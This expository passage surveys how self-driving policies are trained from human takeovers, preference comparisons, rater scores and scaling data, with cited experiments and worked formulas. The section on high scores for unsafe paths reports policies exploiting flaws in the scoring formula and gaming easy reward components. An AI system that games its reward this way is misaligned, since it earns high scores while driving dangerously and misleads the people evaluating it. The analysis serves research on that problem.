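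Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a kart that leaves the track falls off. A human expert supplied the steering. The policy was a weighted sum of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel image, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps by the expert, because the laps were very similar and did not include recoveries from the policy's mistakes. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15.

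They found the same plateau in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program with full access to the game served as the expert. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The imitating policy often got stuck against one and had no example of how to get free. DAgger added such examples because the expert labeled what to do when the policy got stuck during training. Both games are far simpler than traffic, but they isolate the effect well because the researchers compared the methods with similar amounts of data. NVIDIA has also reported a plateau in closed-loop driving, discussed in the section on how quickly errors fall.

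Labeling every state is difficult in a real car because the expert has to indicate how they would steer while the policy is steering, and the policy may hit something. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the human decides when to take over and drives until the situation is safe again. Developers then add the human's driving to the training data. Another variant, intervention-weighted regression, also gives extra weight to the examples from takeovers.

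The weighting can matter a great deal. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the two variants in the driving simulator MetaDrive, after first training both on up to 50,000 steps of human driving. HG-DAgger reached its destination in 20 percent of test drives and the weighted variant in 61 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that HG-DAgger learned too little from the few critical moments in its data. They ran these two experiments only once, unlike most of the others, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

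Letting the human drive part of the time brings back some covariate shift, because the training data then includes states that the policy would not reach alone. Huang and colleagues give a bound on this mismatch:

mismatch ≤ β × γ/(1 − γ) × D.

Here D is the average disagreement between the human's actions and the policy's, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and β is the share of takeovers, weighted by how much the human and the policy disagree. Ordinary imitation has a bound of the same form with β = 1. As the policy needs fewer takeovers, β falls, and the training data comes closer to what the policy encounters when it drives alone.

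### What developers learn from a takeover

In the earlier example, a Tesla let a good gap go by and then started its left turn as three cars came toward it. If the driver brakes, the log contains both the path the car was about to follow, which the driver rejected, and the braking, which is an example of what to do from that exact position. The timing of the takeover also indicates that something was already going wrong in the preceding seconds, when the car passed up the good gap. Developers can use all of this without asking the driver to explain anything. They can also turn the rejected path and the correction into a preference pair, which the next section covers.

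Reinforcement learning can pass the judgment about the takeover back to earlier decisions. In Huang and colleagues' method, a network Q estimates how good each action is. At a takeover, the training software lowers the value of the car's action relative to the correction by minimizing

Q(s, car's action) − Q(s, correction).

There is no other reward. The value of an earlier action depends on the value of the situation it leads to, multiplied by γ for each step in between. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a value of −1 at the takeover counts as about −0.74 three seconds earlier. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the decisions that led to the takeover.

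Huang and colleagues also interpret the absence of a takeover as a sign that the car is driving as the person wants. This is much weaker evidence than a takeover, because the person may have missed a mistake or tolerated it.

Like mismatches between the software's plan and the driver's action, takeovers also pick out rare events that no engineer thought of in advance.

### Human guidance in a simulator

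In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), Wu, Huang and colleagues tested human takeovers with 40 participants during reinforcement learning. The journal *Engineering* published the study as *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (2022). The simulated car had to overtake three slower vehicles on a two-lane road while two pedestrians crossed. A participant took control by turning the steering wheel more than 5 degrees and gave it back by holding the wheel still for 0.2 seconds.

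Their method, Hug-DRL, trains the policy both to choose actions with a high estimated value and to imitate the human's corrections. The weight of the imitation term is

ω = λᵏ × (max(exp(Q(s, human) − Q(s, policy)), 1) − 1),

where Q(s, human) and Q(s, policy) are the estimated values of the two actions, k counts the training drives so far, and λ is slightly below 1. If the human's action has an estimated value 0.5 higher than the policy's, the expression in the outer brackets is about 0.65. If it is lower, the weight is zero, and the policy does not imitate it. The factor λᵏ gradually reduces the human's influence as training continues.

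In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers guided the training. The final reward was 31.9 percent better with Hug-DRL than with reinforcement learning alone, while two older ways of using human takeovers improved it by 14.2 and 7.1 percent. Wu and colleagues then tested the policies in five new scenarios:

| Training method | Test drives completed |
|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning without human guidance | 84.6% |
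| DAgger | 84.6% |
| Older human-guided method that changes only the value estimates | 76.9% |
| Ordinary imitation | 73.1% |
| Older human-guided method with a fixed imitation weight | 65.3% |

Both older human-guided methods had improved training, but in testing they did worse than no guidance at all. Wu and colleagues suggest that some poor human actions made the resulting policies less robust. The percentages are consistent with a total of 26 test drives and, if so, 84.6 and 76.9 percent differ by only two drives. The result is weaker evidence for an exact ranking of the methods than for the claim that human input can do harm when the training method handles it badly.

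### Training on the second before a takeover

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy can learn from the moments before a takeover as well as from the correction. Their method, TakeVLA, starts with a driving model that writes a short statement of what to do and then plans a path. The expert that takes over is a rule-based planner with complete information about the simulated scene, so the experiment tests the training method without the delays and inconsistencies of real drivers.

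The planner takes over for 2.5 seconds if it would slow down behind another vehicle and the model has not responded for half a second, if a collision is less than a second away at current speeds, or if the car is stuck in dense traffic. The model learns to copy the planner's driving after the takeover. There is no expert driving to copy for the second before the takeover, so the model learns to write a warning instead. For example, the training software replaces an instruction to "Decelerate to stay behind" another vehicle with one to stop now to avoid a collision. Because the model's planned path depends on what it writes, an earlier warning can lead to earlier braking.

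Each of three training rounds added about 40,000 examples from after takeovers and 10,000 from before them. The original training used 3.1 million frames. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the takeover scenes. On the 220 routes of the simulated benchmark Bench2Drive, the average driving score rose from 84.79 to 89.72 out of 100, and the share of routes completed without a violation rose from 64.8 to 73.7 percent. Average time to collision, which is the time until the car would hit something ahead if neither changed speed, rose by 11.76 percent.

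In the first round, takeover data alone raised the driving score by 1.4 points. Adding data from the one second before each takeover raised it by only another half point, but lengthened the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. The earlier data therefore mainly increased the safety margin.

Results were best when 20 percent of the training examples came from takeovers, and worst when all of them did. A policy trained only on emergencies can lose some of what it learned about ordinary driving. DAgger keeps its earlier examples for the same reason.

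### Takeovers from production cars

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) uses logs of takeovers by drivers and safety testers in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after a takeover. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 logs, about 186 hours of driving.

A simple approach would be to imitate what happened in each log. If the driver braked late, however, the policy would learn to brake late. Ren and colleagues therefore look for a better path to imitate at each moment in the six seconds before a takeover:

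1. They shift the human's correction earlier, by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.
2. They add the driving model's own 32 candidate paths and three randomly altered copies of each.
3. A separate network, the scorer, rates all the candidates for that scene.
4. If the best candidate scores clearly higher than the recorded path, it becomes the new training target. Otherwise the recorded path remains.
5. They retrain the part of the driving model that plans and selects paths.

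If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the shifted path is

p(s + Δ) − p(Δ).

With Δ = 2, a swerve that would have begun in three seconds begins in one. Subtracting p(Δ) makes the shifted path start at the car's current position. Ren and colleagues replace a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 meters per second or its starting direction differs by more than 30 degrees.

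The scorer learns to rate paths close to the recorded one highly when the recording shows ordinary driving or driving after a takeover. For the six seconds before a takeover, it learns to rate the recorded path lower than the alternatives. The training doesn't treat any particular alternative as right, because the car never drove those paths and their outcomes are unknown.

To test the result, Ren and colleagues reconstructed 596 scenes from other takeover logs, with camera and lidar data that changed as the simulated car moved. The table gives the share of drives that passed automated checks, including checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and curbs:

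| Situation | Original model | Direct imitation of the logs | Training on improved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All 587 valid scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

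Direct imitation helped overall, especially with left turns, but did slightly worse than the original model in two of the five situations. The improved targets helped in all five. For left turns, the original model succeeded in 20 of 47 scenes and the new one in 34.

The other vehicles in these scenes repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the car. All the scenes came from takeovers, where the original model was likely to do badly, so the results do not show whether ordinary driving stayed as good. Neither this study nor TakeVLA includes a comparison model that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary driving, so some of the gain over the original models could come from additional training in general. Additional training cannot explain the differences between methods in Ren and colleagues' study, because those methods had the same data and training budget.

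### Late and unnecessary takeovers

Drivers need time to notice a problem, decide that the car will not solve it, and act. At 45 mph, a car travels 20 meters for each second of delay. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that this delay is often substantial. In a separate comparison, shifting corrections by up to 1.5 seconds gave a success rate of 75.9 percent, and adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5 percent.

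Researchers can also shift a correction too early, so that it no longer fits the road and traffic as it did at the time of the takeover. In two of Ren and colleagues' examples, a turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, some shifted paths left the drivable area. The method therefore also considers the model's own plans. When the researchers left out the randomly altered copies of those plans, success fell to 73.2 percent.

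An earlier correction also cannot teach the policy to respond to something it could not yet observe. If a pedestrian was hidden behind a parked van two seconds before the driver braked, the policy's camera images from that moment show no reason to brake. The policy may instead learn to brake for parked vans in general, which is sometimes sensible, or for some irrelevant detail of the scene. Gao and colleagues think a similar problem limited TakeVLA, because the planner had information that the model's front camera did not provide. TakeVLA's driving score rose by 3.0 points in the first round and by 1.9 in the next two combined, and its average time to collision stopped improving after the first round.

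Drivers also take over when nothing dangerous is happening. They may want to change lanes sooner, stop for coffee or avoid annoying the driver behind them. In Ren and colleagues' data, problems with following the route accounted for 35.8 percent of the raw takeovers and obstacle avoidance for 22.3 percent. Some of these takeovers are useful, since a missed turn is a mistake and passengers care about comfort. But if a driver takes over from a car that was driving well, treating the previous six seconds as bad teaches the policy to avoid good driving.

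Ren and colleagues address this by keeping the recorded path unless an alternative scores clearly higher. They replaced only about a third of the paths before takeovers. A version without these restrictions replaced 78 percent and succeeded in 79.4 percent of scenes, compared with 81.4 percent for the restricted version, a difference of 12 scenes. The restrictions seem to help a little. However, the scorer learns from the same logs and counts the seconds before every takeover as bad, so it cannot independently identify unnecessary takeovers. The test is also poor at detecting excessive caution, because a policy can avoid many collisions by hesitating more.

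### Drivers with different skill and attention

The theory behind DAgger assumes an expert worth imitating, but a car's owner may be inexperienced, tired or distracted. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants who had practiced for 30 minutes had an average training reward of −0.21, compared with −0.48 for those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), nor was the difference between people with and without a driving license. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method does not require skilled people, but the measured difference between practiced and unpracticed participants was not small, and a study with so few participants could easily miss a real effect.

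The weight ω in Hug-DRL is one way to discount poor human input, because it cancels the influence of actions with a lower estimated value than the policy's own. But these estimates are least reliable early in training, when human input would help most.

Huang and colleagues check the person's actions against a traffic model, which combines a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead with a rule for changing lanes. When the person takes over, several value networks rate the person's action and the traffic model's action. The car carries out the person's action only if its average rating is high enough compared with the traffic model's. For example, a person may steer around a roadblock correctly but then continue toward the edge of the road. The car uses the person's steering to get around the roadblock, then switches to the traffic model before it can leave the road.

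The table compares this method with an earlier one, HACO, that always trusts the person. It gives the number of safety violations during training, which the simulator counts when the car collides with something:

| Person supervising | HACO | With the traffic model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 hours of practice in the simulator | 36.6 | 16.6 |
| Less than one hour of practice | 165.5 | 35.2 |

The traffic model helped most when the person was inexperienced, as Huang and colleagues intended. But they compared skill levels only once, so the result may partly reflect the particular people involved.

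Huang and colleagues also prove that combining the two sources of correction gives an expected result at least as good as the traffic model alone. The proof assumes that the value networks choose correctly between the two, and by default those networks learn from earlier demonstrations by a skilled person. The guaranteed minimum is also low. The traffic model alone completed only 31 percent of test drives, compared with 85 percent for the trained policy. The traffic model often failed because it got stuck behind cones or broken-down vehicles, and in those scenes the method works only if the networks choose the person's correction over the traffic model's.

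Even skilled people become less attentive over a long session. *Human as AI Mentor* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, therefore trains the policy to avoid actions that lead to takeovers, with the aim of reducing the work of supervising it. Wu and colleagues reduced the work by letting people intervene in only 30 of every 100 training drives and switching off their screens during the rest. The share of steps under human control fell from 25 to 15 percent, participants reported a lower workload, and the final reward was about the same. Drivers on public roads cannot take such breaks, because they may have to take over at any moment.

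### When takeovers become rare

A better policy needs fewer takeovers, so each mile provides fewer corrections, but a large fleet can make up for some of this loss. Tesla's customers were covering 29 million miles a day in May 2026. If drivers had to prevent an accident once every 1,000 miles, that distance would produce 29,000 useful takeovers a day. At once every million miles, it would produce 29 a day, spread over many kinds of hazard.

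As the software improves, unnecessary takeovers may not become rarer as quickly as dangerous mistakes do. Suppose drivers take over for their own convenience once every 500 miles, however good the software is. If they also have to correct a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, one takeover in three corrects a dangerous mistake. If dangerous mistakes occur only once every 100,000 miles, the share falls to about one in 200. Developers then depend more on methods that separate the two kinds of takeover, and existing experiments provide little evidence of how well those methods would work when so few takeovers correct dangerous mistakes.

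A driver who has not had to intervene for months is also more likely to be looking elsewhere when the car makes a serious mistake. Drivers may therefore be slowest to correct the rarest errors. If a driver reacts too late to prevent a crash, the log contains the mistake but no example of a successful recovery.

Driverless cars have nobody on board to take over, although remote staff can help them, as the section on driverless miles describes. Their developers need another way to identify poor driving and find a better alternative. They can use an automated evaluator, such as Waymo's Critic, or have people review recordings.

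## The case for human ratings and comparisons

People can also correct a policy without driving, by rating paths the car could take in a recorded or simulated scene or by choosing the better of two. Yang and colleagues argue that such comparisons are easier to obtain than other kinds of guidance, and that they suit driving because a car often has several feasible paths and has to pick the most appropriate one.

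### Judging instead of driving

DAgger requires a person to supply the right steering while the policy drives. In *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019) looked for an easier task. A person drove in a simulator, well for 20 minutes and deliberately badly for 40, swerving or drifting to one side and coming back. A critic then reviewed the driving using a steering wheel, turning it left wherever the car should have steered further left. The critic only had to get the direction and rough size of the error right.

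Software converted each correction into a rating f between −1 and 1, and training minimized

f × (driver's steering angle − policy's steering angle)².

Training moves the policy toward what the driver did if the rating is positive and away from it if the rating is negative. The resulting policy drove more than 1.5 times as long as a policy trained only to imitate before crashing or leaving the road.

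A bad rating does not show what would have been better. Suppose the driver steered at −1, the right angle was +1, and the policy currently steers at −2. Pushing the policy away from −1 would move it further from +1. A comparison between two paths avoids this problem because it includes a better alternative.

Raters can approve several good paths for the same scene, whereas a recording contains only the path the driver took. They can also reject a path that edges into the crosswalk, a mistake that would seldom appear in recordings of careful drivers. Ratings therefore provide more information about each scene, but they do not add scenes that nobody has recorded or simulated.

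### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method comes from the training of chatbots and has three steps:

1. Raters see two candidate paths for the same scene and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a network R(o, y) that scores path y given observation o.
3. They train the policy by reinforcement learning to choose paths with high scores, while keeping it close to the imitation-trained policy.

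The second step uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If y⁺ is the preferred path and y⁻ the rejected one, the probability that a rater makes this choice is

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(R(o, y⁺) − R(o, y⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two paths with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring path's chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every path in a scene changes none of these probabilities, so the reward model learns which path is better but not whether it is safe.

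In the third step, developers maximize the average of

R(o, y) − β log(π(y | o) / π₀(y | o))

over the paths that the policy π chooses. Here π₀ is the imitation-trained policy, log is the natural logarithm and β sets the strength of the pull toward π₀. The best possible policy under this objective is

π(y | o) ∝ π₀(y | o) × e^(R(o, y)/β).

For example, suppose the imitation-trained policy takes a gap 60 percent of the time and waits 40 percent of the time, and the reward model scores waiting 0.1 higher. After training with β = 0.1, the policy waits 64 percent of the time. With β = 0.02, it waits 99 percent of the time. This kind of training cannot teach a maneuver to which the imitation-trained policy gives zero probability, however high the maneuver's score.

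Developers want the pull toward π₀ because a reward model is reliable only for paths similar to those that raters have judged.

### Training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, needs no separate reward model. The last formula can be rearranged to express the difference in reward between two paths through the probabilities that π and π₀ give them. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula produces a loss that developers can minimize directly:

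loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | o)/π₀(y⁺ | o)) − log(π(y⁻ | o)/π₀(y⁻ | o))]).

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one. The expression in square brackets is then log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.386. Multiplied by 0.1, it gives 0.139, and the loss is

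−log σ(0.139) = 0.626.

With β = 1, the same change would cut the loss to 0.223 and leave much less to gain from moving further. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to where it started.

The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it also falls to 0.626 if the preferred path becomes half as likely and the rejected path becomes one-eighth as likely. The policy then shifts toward paths that nobody has judged, which is why developers often combine DPO with imitation.

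### How Waymo selected and rated rare scenes

Waymo has published a dataset with human ratings of rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 segments, each with 20 seconds of video from eight cameras. The segments include cyclists losing control, animals on the road and cars cutting in aggressively.

The team illustrates its selection method with 6.4 million miles of recent driving. Software applied rules for each category of scene, using objects, maps and movements that Waymo's systems had already labeled, and kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. People then reviewed these miles and kept about 30 percent, or 0.03 percent of the original driving. Most of the rules describe kinds of hazard that engineers had already thought of. For one other category, Gemini searched the database for unusual objects.

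The rating then had four steps:

1. A rater watches the segment and marks the critical moment, when the hazard is visible and the recorded car has just begun to respond.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible five-second paths, and software picks a varied selection, usually fewer than 12.
3. The rater chooses three of these, including at least one good path.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. If a path has several faults at once, the rater may deduct more.

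Under these rules, a path with a single safety violation can keep 8 points, as many as a safe path that brakes unnecessarily and makes poor progress.

The *rater feedback score* (RFS) measures how close a policy's plan comes to a highly rated path. For a path that raters gave s points, software compares its position with the policy's after three seconds and again after five, and calculates

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0).

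To find m, the software divides the distance between the two positions along the road by one tolerance and the sideways distance by another, and takes the larger result. At 11 meters per second (25 mph) or more, the tolerances are 4 meters along the road and 1 meter sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 meters after five. At walking pace they are half as large. At each time, the policy gets its highest score among the three rated paths. The RFS is the average of the two scores, with a minimum of 4.

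Suppose a fast-moving car's plan is within the tolerances of a path rated 10 at three seconds but is 2.7 meters to one side of it at five seconds. Then m is 1.5 at five seconds, and the score for that time drops to 3.2. If neither of the other rated paths is a better match, the RFS is 6.6.

The usual alternative is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the planned path and a single reference path, normally the recorded one. Xu, Lin and colleagues compared ADE with the RFS for 19 models submitted by outside teams. They found only a "mild" correlation and gave no coefficient. WayNet had one of the best ADEs but a lower RFS than most models, while HMVLM had one of the best RFS results despite a worse ADE than many. The RFS is also based on distance, but a policy can score well on it by planning a good path that the recorded car did not take.

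### Using the ratings as a reward

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model by imitation on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. They then used the RFS as the reward for reinforcement learning on 479 rated scenes. For each scene, the model proposed eight paths, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. This raised the RFS on Waymo's official test from 7.91 to 7.99, the highest in the company's 2025 challenge.

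Imitation contributed far more than the ratings did. On the validation scenes, the underlying model scored 5.59 before it was trained to drive and 8.12 after imitation alone, almost the same as the 8.13 scored by the recorded cars' own paths. However, the second stage used only one rated moment from each of 479 scenes, so its small improvement doesn't show that more ratings would add little.

Xu, Lin and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward matters. They point to AutoVLA, a similar model trained with displacement error as its reward, which scored 7.56. But the two models were also trained on different driving data, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

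### Human likeness and safety rules

A path that looks human can still be dangerous, for two reasons given in *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). When there is little room, a small deviation from the human's path can be enough to leave the lane or hit something. The direction of the deviation also matters, but ordinary imitation penalizes both directions equally. For example, when the car ahead brakes hard, stopping a meter short of where the human stopped is usually harmless, but stopping a meter beyond it may cause a collision.

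Their policy chooses among 8,192 standard paths. In the first stage of training, the target probability of each path is proportional to

(similarity to the human's path)^0.1 × (rule score).

The rule score, which comes from the NAVSIM benchmark, multiplies a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort by two factors, one for avoiding collisions and one for staying on the road. Reducing a path's similarity to a tenth lowers its target probability by only about 21 percent, while reducing its rule score to a tenth lowers it by 90 percent.

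The second stage is DPO. The software samples 1,024 paths from the policy and takes the one with the highest combined score as the preferred path. For the rejected path, Shang and colleagues use the one closest to the human's among those with a rule score below 0.3, because the lowest-scoring path may be too easy a comparison to teach the policy much. The policy thus learns to avoid the unsafe paths that imitation alone would make it most likely to choose.

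| Training | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Similarity to human driving only | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 87.2 |
| Similarity and rules | 88.8 |
| With DPO, rejecting the lowest-scoring path | 89.3 |
| With DPO, rejecting an unsafe but human-like path | 90.0 |

The better pairs raised DPO's gain from 0.5 to 1.2 points. This supports a warning by Yang and colleagues that preference training may achieve little if the paths in a pair do not present a meaningful trade-off, such as between comfort and safety.

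The software derived every preference in this experiment from recorded driving and the rules, without human raters. The final test score also came from the rules, so the gain does not show that the policy became safer in ways the rules don't measure. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed score of this kind cannot capture every risk.

### Pairs from takeovers

Takeovers can also supply preference pairs. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested such pairs in simulation, replacing the human driver with a rule-based planner that had perfect information. The planner took over for two seconds when it detected a collision risk or when its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. The planner's action was then labeled as preferred and the policy's most probable action as rejected.

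Each training round began with imitation of the planner's corrections, as in DAgger. The team then trained on the pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. The table shows results on the simulated benchmark Bench2Drive:

| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitation of corrections | 63.64 | 29.82% |
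| Preference pairs | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Both, repeated for four rounds | 71.39 | 40.83% |

Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes the right action more likely but does not suppress the wrong one, and that preference training does little until the policy can produce the right action. Results stopped improving after the fourth round. They attribute this to the underlying model, which could not distinguish red traffic lights from green ones.

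Some of these pairs may teach the policy to avoid good driving, just as unnecessary takeovers can. For example, the planner might steer left around an obstacle that the policy was about to pass safely on the right.

### Judgment in unseen situations

Ratings would be most valuable if a policy could apply what it learned from them to situations no rater had seen. One reason to expect this is that standards of good driving may be simpler than driving itself. The rule "do not force a cyclist to brake" applies at thousands of intersections, although the right steering and speed differ at each one. But a reward model must detect from its input whether a path would force the cyclist to brake. That input is everything the policy observes plus a candidate path, so it has at least as many dimensions as the policy's input. Learning from judgments requires less data only if the judgments depend on fewer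 quantities than the driving does.

In a separate run, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of the rated scenes, and the RFS also rose on the remaining 63, which is some evidence that the improvement generalizes. The improvement was larger for a model that had first learned from the Japanese recordings, so the benefit of ratings seems to depend on how well the policy already drives.

Liu and colleagues tested their policy, without further training, on a different benchmark with hidden hazards. The takeover training raised its average score from 68.17 to 76.67, and its score in the left-turn scenes from 64.32 to 76.41. These gains combine the effects of imitation and preference pairs. The judgments came from a planner that applied the same rules every time, so they varied less than human judgments would.

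Beck and colleagues had less success training a network to predict the critic's ratings themselves from the camera image and the steering angle. Its predictions seemed to depend mainly on the image. Most driving near the edge of the road had earned bad ratings, except for the brief moment when the driver steered back. The network had apparently learned that being near the edge is bad, which is little help in choosing how to steer away from it.

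The usefulness of human judgments also depends on where the scenes come from. Liu and colleagues' pairs come from states that the policy reached while driving, so they help against covariate shift. Waymo's raters judge alternatives at one moment of a recorded drive, so their ratings can teach the policy to choose a better path from there, but not to recover from a position that the recorded car never reached.

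### What raters see and how far they agree

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently people judge planned paths. Five people looked at 151 Waymo validation scenes and decided whether a planned path added any threat compared with the recorded one. The labels from the three who were researchers on the project overlapped by 79 percent, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The other two were less consistent and found it hard to imagine the car's motion from a path drawn on camera images.

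Two of the three researchers had also given inconsistent answers at first. They became more consistent after the team added more examples to the instructions, so the high agreement partly reflects a shared standard they had learned. Some disagreements came from different driving styles, and others came from mistakes, such as taking a two-way road for a one-way road or overlooking that a path crossed a double yellow line.

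A reward model combines raters' differing preferences into a single score for each option. If 70 percent of raters prefer waiting and 30 percent prefer going, the Bradley–Terry formula scores waiting log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher than going. The gap is the same whether every rater was slightly unsure or two groups firmly disagreed. More ratings make this average more precise but do not show which group is right.

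Raters also see only a short part of the drive. The raters in Sun and colleagues' study could play back only the preceding second, and half of their measured decisions took less than five seconds. Waymo's raters had a full 20-second scene, but the paths they rated ended after five seconds. Sun and colleagues found that a path's distance from the recorded one indicated threats better when measured over five seconds than over three, because mistakes such as choosing the wrong lane before a turn take time to become visible, and some probably take longer than five seconds.

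Waymo's raters could also compare each candidate path with what other road users did next in the recording, which a car can't know when it chooses a path. For example, a path that passes close behind a cyclist looks safe if the recording shows that the cyclist kept going. But the cyclist might have reacted differently if the car had taken a different path from the one recorded.

### High scores for unsafe paths

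Reinforcement learning favors whatever earns the highest score, including paths that score higher than they should. Sun and colleagues sorted planned paths into ten bands by RFS and found that 40 percent of the paths in the top band still added a threat compared with the recorded path.

Three of the examples from Sun and colleagues received a perfect score of 10. In one, the planned path failed to yield to a cyclist, and in another it crept into an intersection where the recorded car stayed still. In both cases, Waymo's raters had given 10 points to a path that did the same, so Sun and colleagues disagree with the raters. In the third example, the top-rated path was a proper left turn, but the planned path headed for the edge of the road and still fell within the scoring formula's tolerances. Better judgment by the raters would not fix this, because the fault is in the formula.

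Sun and colleagues also tested their own reconstruction of Poutine, whose RFS was close to that of the original before reinforcement learning. The reconstruction added a threat in 65 percent of scenes. About half of these cases concerned driving quality, and collision risks appeared in 17 percent of all scenes. The test is strict because the team asked raters to mark every plausible threat. It also uses the recorded path as its standard again, although raters could accept a different path that added no danger. The reconstruction had not learned from the RFS, so the result does not show whether using the score as a reward makes such errors more common.

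The minimum score can also cause problems in training, because a slightly bad path and a disastrous one can both receive 4 points. The reward may then not favor the less dangerous path. Yang and colleagues warn that when a reward adds up several qualities, a policy can raise its total by exploiting an easy component without driving better overall. They recommend checking the components separately. Keeping the policy close to the imitation-trained one limits such exploitation, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from good ratings.

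### AI models as raters

Human ratings take time, so *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the comparisons. A Waymo prediction model proposed 12 paths for each scene. Gemini received camera images from the current moment and the previous four seconds, the car's speed and route, and an overhead view of each path. It described the scene, identified important objects and risks, and then chose one path. Pairing the chosen path with each of the others gave 11 preference pairs per scene.

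The team combined these pairs with imitation of the path that human raters had scored highest:

| Training | RFS | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7.29 | 3.20 m |
| DPO with Gemini's pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, and DPO with human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, and DPO with Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The full method raised the RFS by 11.94 percent over the pretrained model and by 4.07 percent over the model tuned by imitation. Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from imitating the paths that people had rated highest. (Displacement error here is the distance from the top-rated path.)

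Gemini's pairs led to a higher RFS than human pairs, but this does not show that Gemini is the better judge. The human ratings provided only three pairs per scene, compared with Gemini's 11. Human pairs also gave a lower displacement error. When the team used Gemini only to select one of the pretrained model's paths, the RFS was just 0.96 percent higher than with the model's most likely path. All 11 remaining paths also count as worse in Gemini's pairs, even if one is almost identical to the winner.

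AI models did much worse when Sun and colleagues asked them whether a planned path added a threat. ChatGPT 5.4-Mini was right in 50 percent of cases and detected only 8 percent of the threats. The nine-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5 was right in 55 percent of cases. Choosing among 12 visibly different paths may be easier than noticing that a small deviation is dangerous, and a larger model might have done better.

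Training Qwen models on the human labels raised their accuracy on new cases to around 80 percent. On cases where the human labelers had agreed, two smaller versions reached 93 and 100 percent, although the 93 percent could have come from a test of only 14 scenes. An AI rater can therefore learn to apply a group's judgment to new scenes, at least when the answer is clear.

Replacing human raters also changes whose judgment the policy learns. Waymo's trained raters follow the company's list of deductions. Gemini's choices depend on its general training and the questions in the prompt, and neither came from people who had compared those paths. The Qwen models learned the standard of a few researchers who had deliberately counted every plausible threat. A policy trained on the Qwen models' judgments might wait at a left turn longer than its passengers, or the drivers behind it, would consider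 reasonable.

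## How quickly errors fall as driving data grows

Supporters of large fleets expect a driving policy's errors to keep falling as recordings accumulate, while skeptics expect improvement to stop before the policy is safe. Several teams have tested this by training similar models on increasing amounts of driving data and measuring their errors. Their datasets are much smaller than Tesla's. The largest, Waymo's, covers 5.6 million miles, about 1/1,800 of the ten billion miles that Musk named.

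The teams summarize their results as scaling laws, usually of the form

error = floor + b × D^(−a),

where D is the amount of data. The exponent a determines how quickly the error approaches the floor. With a = 0.4, for example, doubling the data removes about 24 percent of the error above the floor. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, if the formula still held that far out.

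### Waymo's 84 models

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on about 500,000 hours of driving. They wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training examples. For each of seven computing budgets, they trained models of different sizes, with the larger ones seeing fewer examples. They then plotted final loss against model size, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget.

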